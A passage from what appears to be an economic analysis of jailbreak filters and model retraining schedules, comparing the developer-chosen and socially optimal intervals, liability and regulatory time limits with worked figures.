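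| Situation | Best interval for society | Interval the developer would choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original example | 93 days | 102 days |
| Ten times as much harm | 52 days | 79 days |
| Filters stay after retraining | 138 days | 275 days |

In the original example, the developer retrains about as often as it should, because it retrains mostly to remove expensive filters. If the filters have to stay, the only benefit of retraining is less harm, and the developer waits twice as long as it should between retrainings. That schedule costs society about $2 million a year more than the best one.

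The developer's choice also depends on how much it cares about false positives, which account for $5,000 of the filter's $8,000 daily cost in the example. A developer that ignored them and bore a quarter of the harm would retrain only once every 158 days. Competition makes developers unlikely to ignore false positives. Axios reported that the looser filters on Fable 5.1 addressed a major criticism from developers.

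If a developer bears too little of the harm, its first response suffers more than its retraining schedule. In the example, the filter prevents $45,000 of harm a day and costs $8,000 a day. A developer that bore less than about 18% of the harm and counted the filter's full cost would lose money by adding it. Without the filter, outsiders would face the whole attack instead of the tenth that a filter lets through.

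#### Liability and required repair times

If developers had to pay for all the harm their jailbroken models caused, they would have a reason to choose the retraining interval that is best for society. Liability should work better here than in the model of Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang, because the developer of a hosted model doesn't have to match its schedule to a customer's. But the harm is hard to prove, because victims of a fraud may never learn that the criminal used an AI model, let alone which one. If victims could prove only a quarter of the harm, the developer would still choose the intervals in the table's last column.

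A government could instead require developers to retrain against each new attack class within a set time. In the example, retraining takes 60 days and a new round starts every 93 days, so the model is retrained against every class within 153 days, and a 180-day limit would change nothing. A 120-day limit would mean starting a round every 60 days, which would cost 10% more than the best schedule. A 90-day limit would mean starting one every 30 days, which would cost about 70% more and require running two rounds at once. With a limit of less than 60 days, the developer would have to skip some of its testing or withdraw the model.

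A regulator that wanted both a filter and a retrained model would need to set two time limits, a few days for the filter and several months for the retraining.
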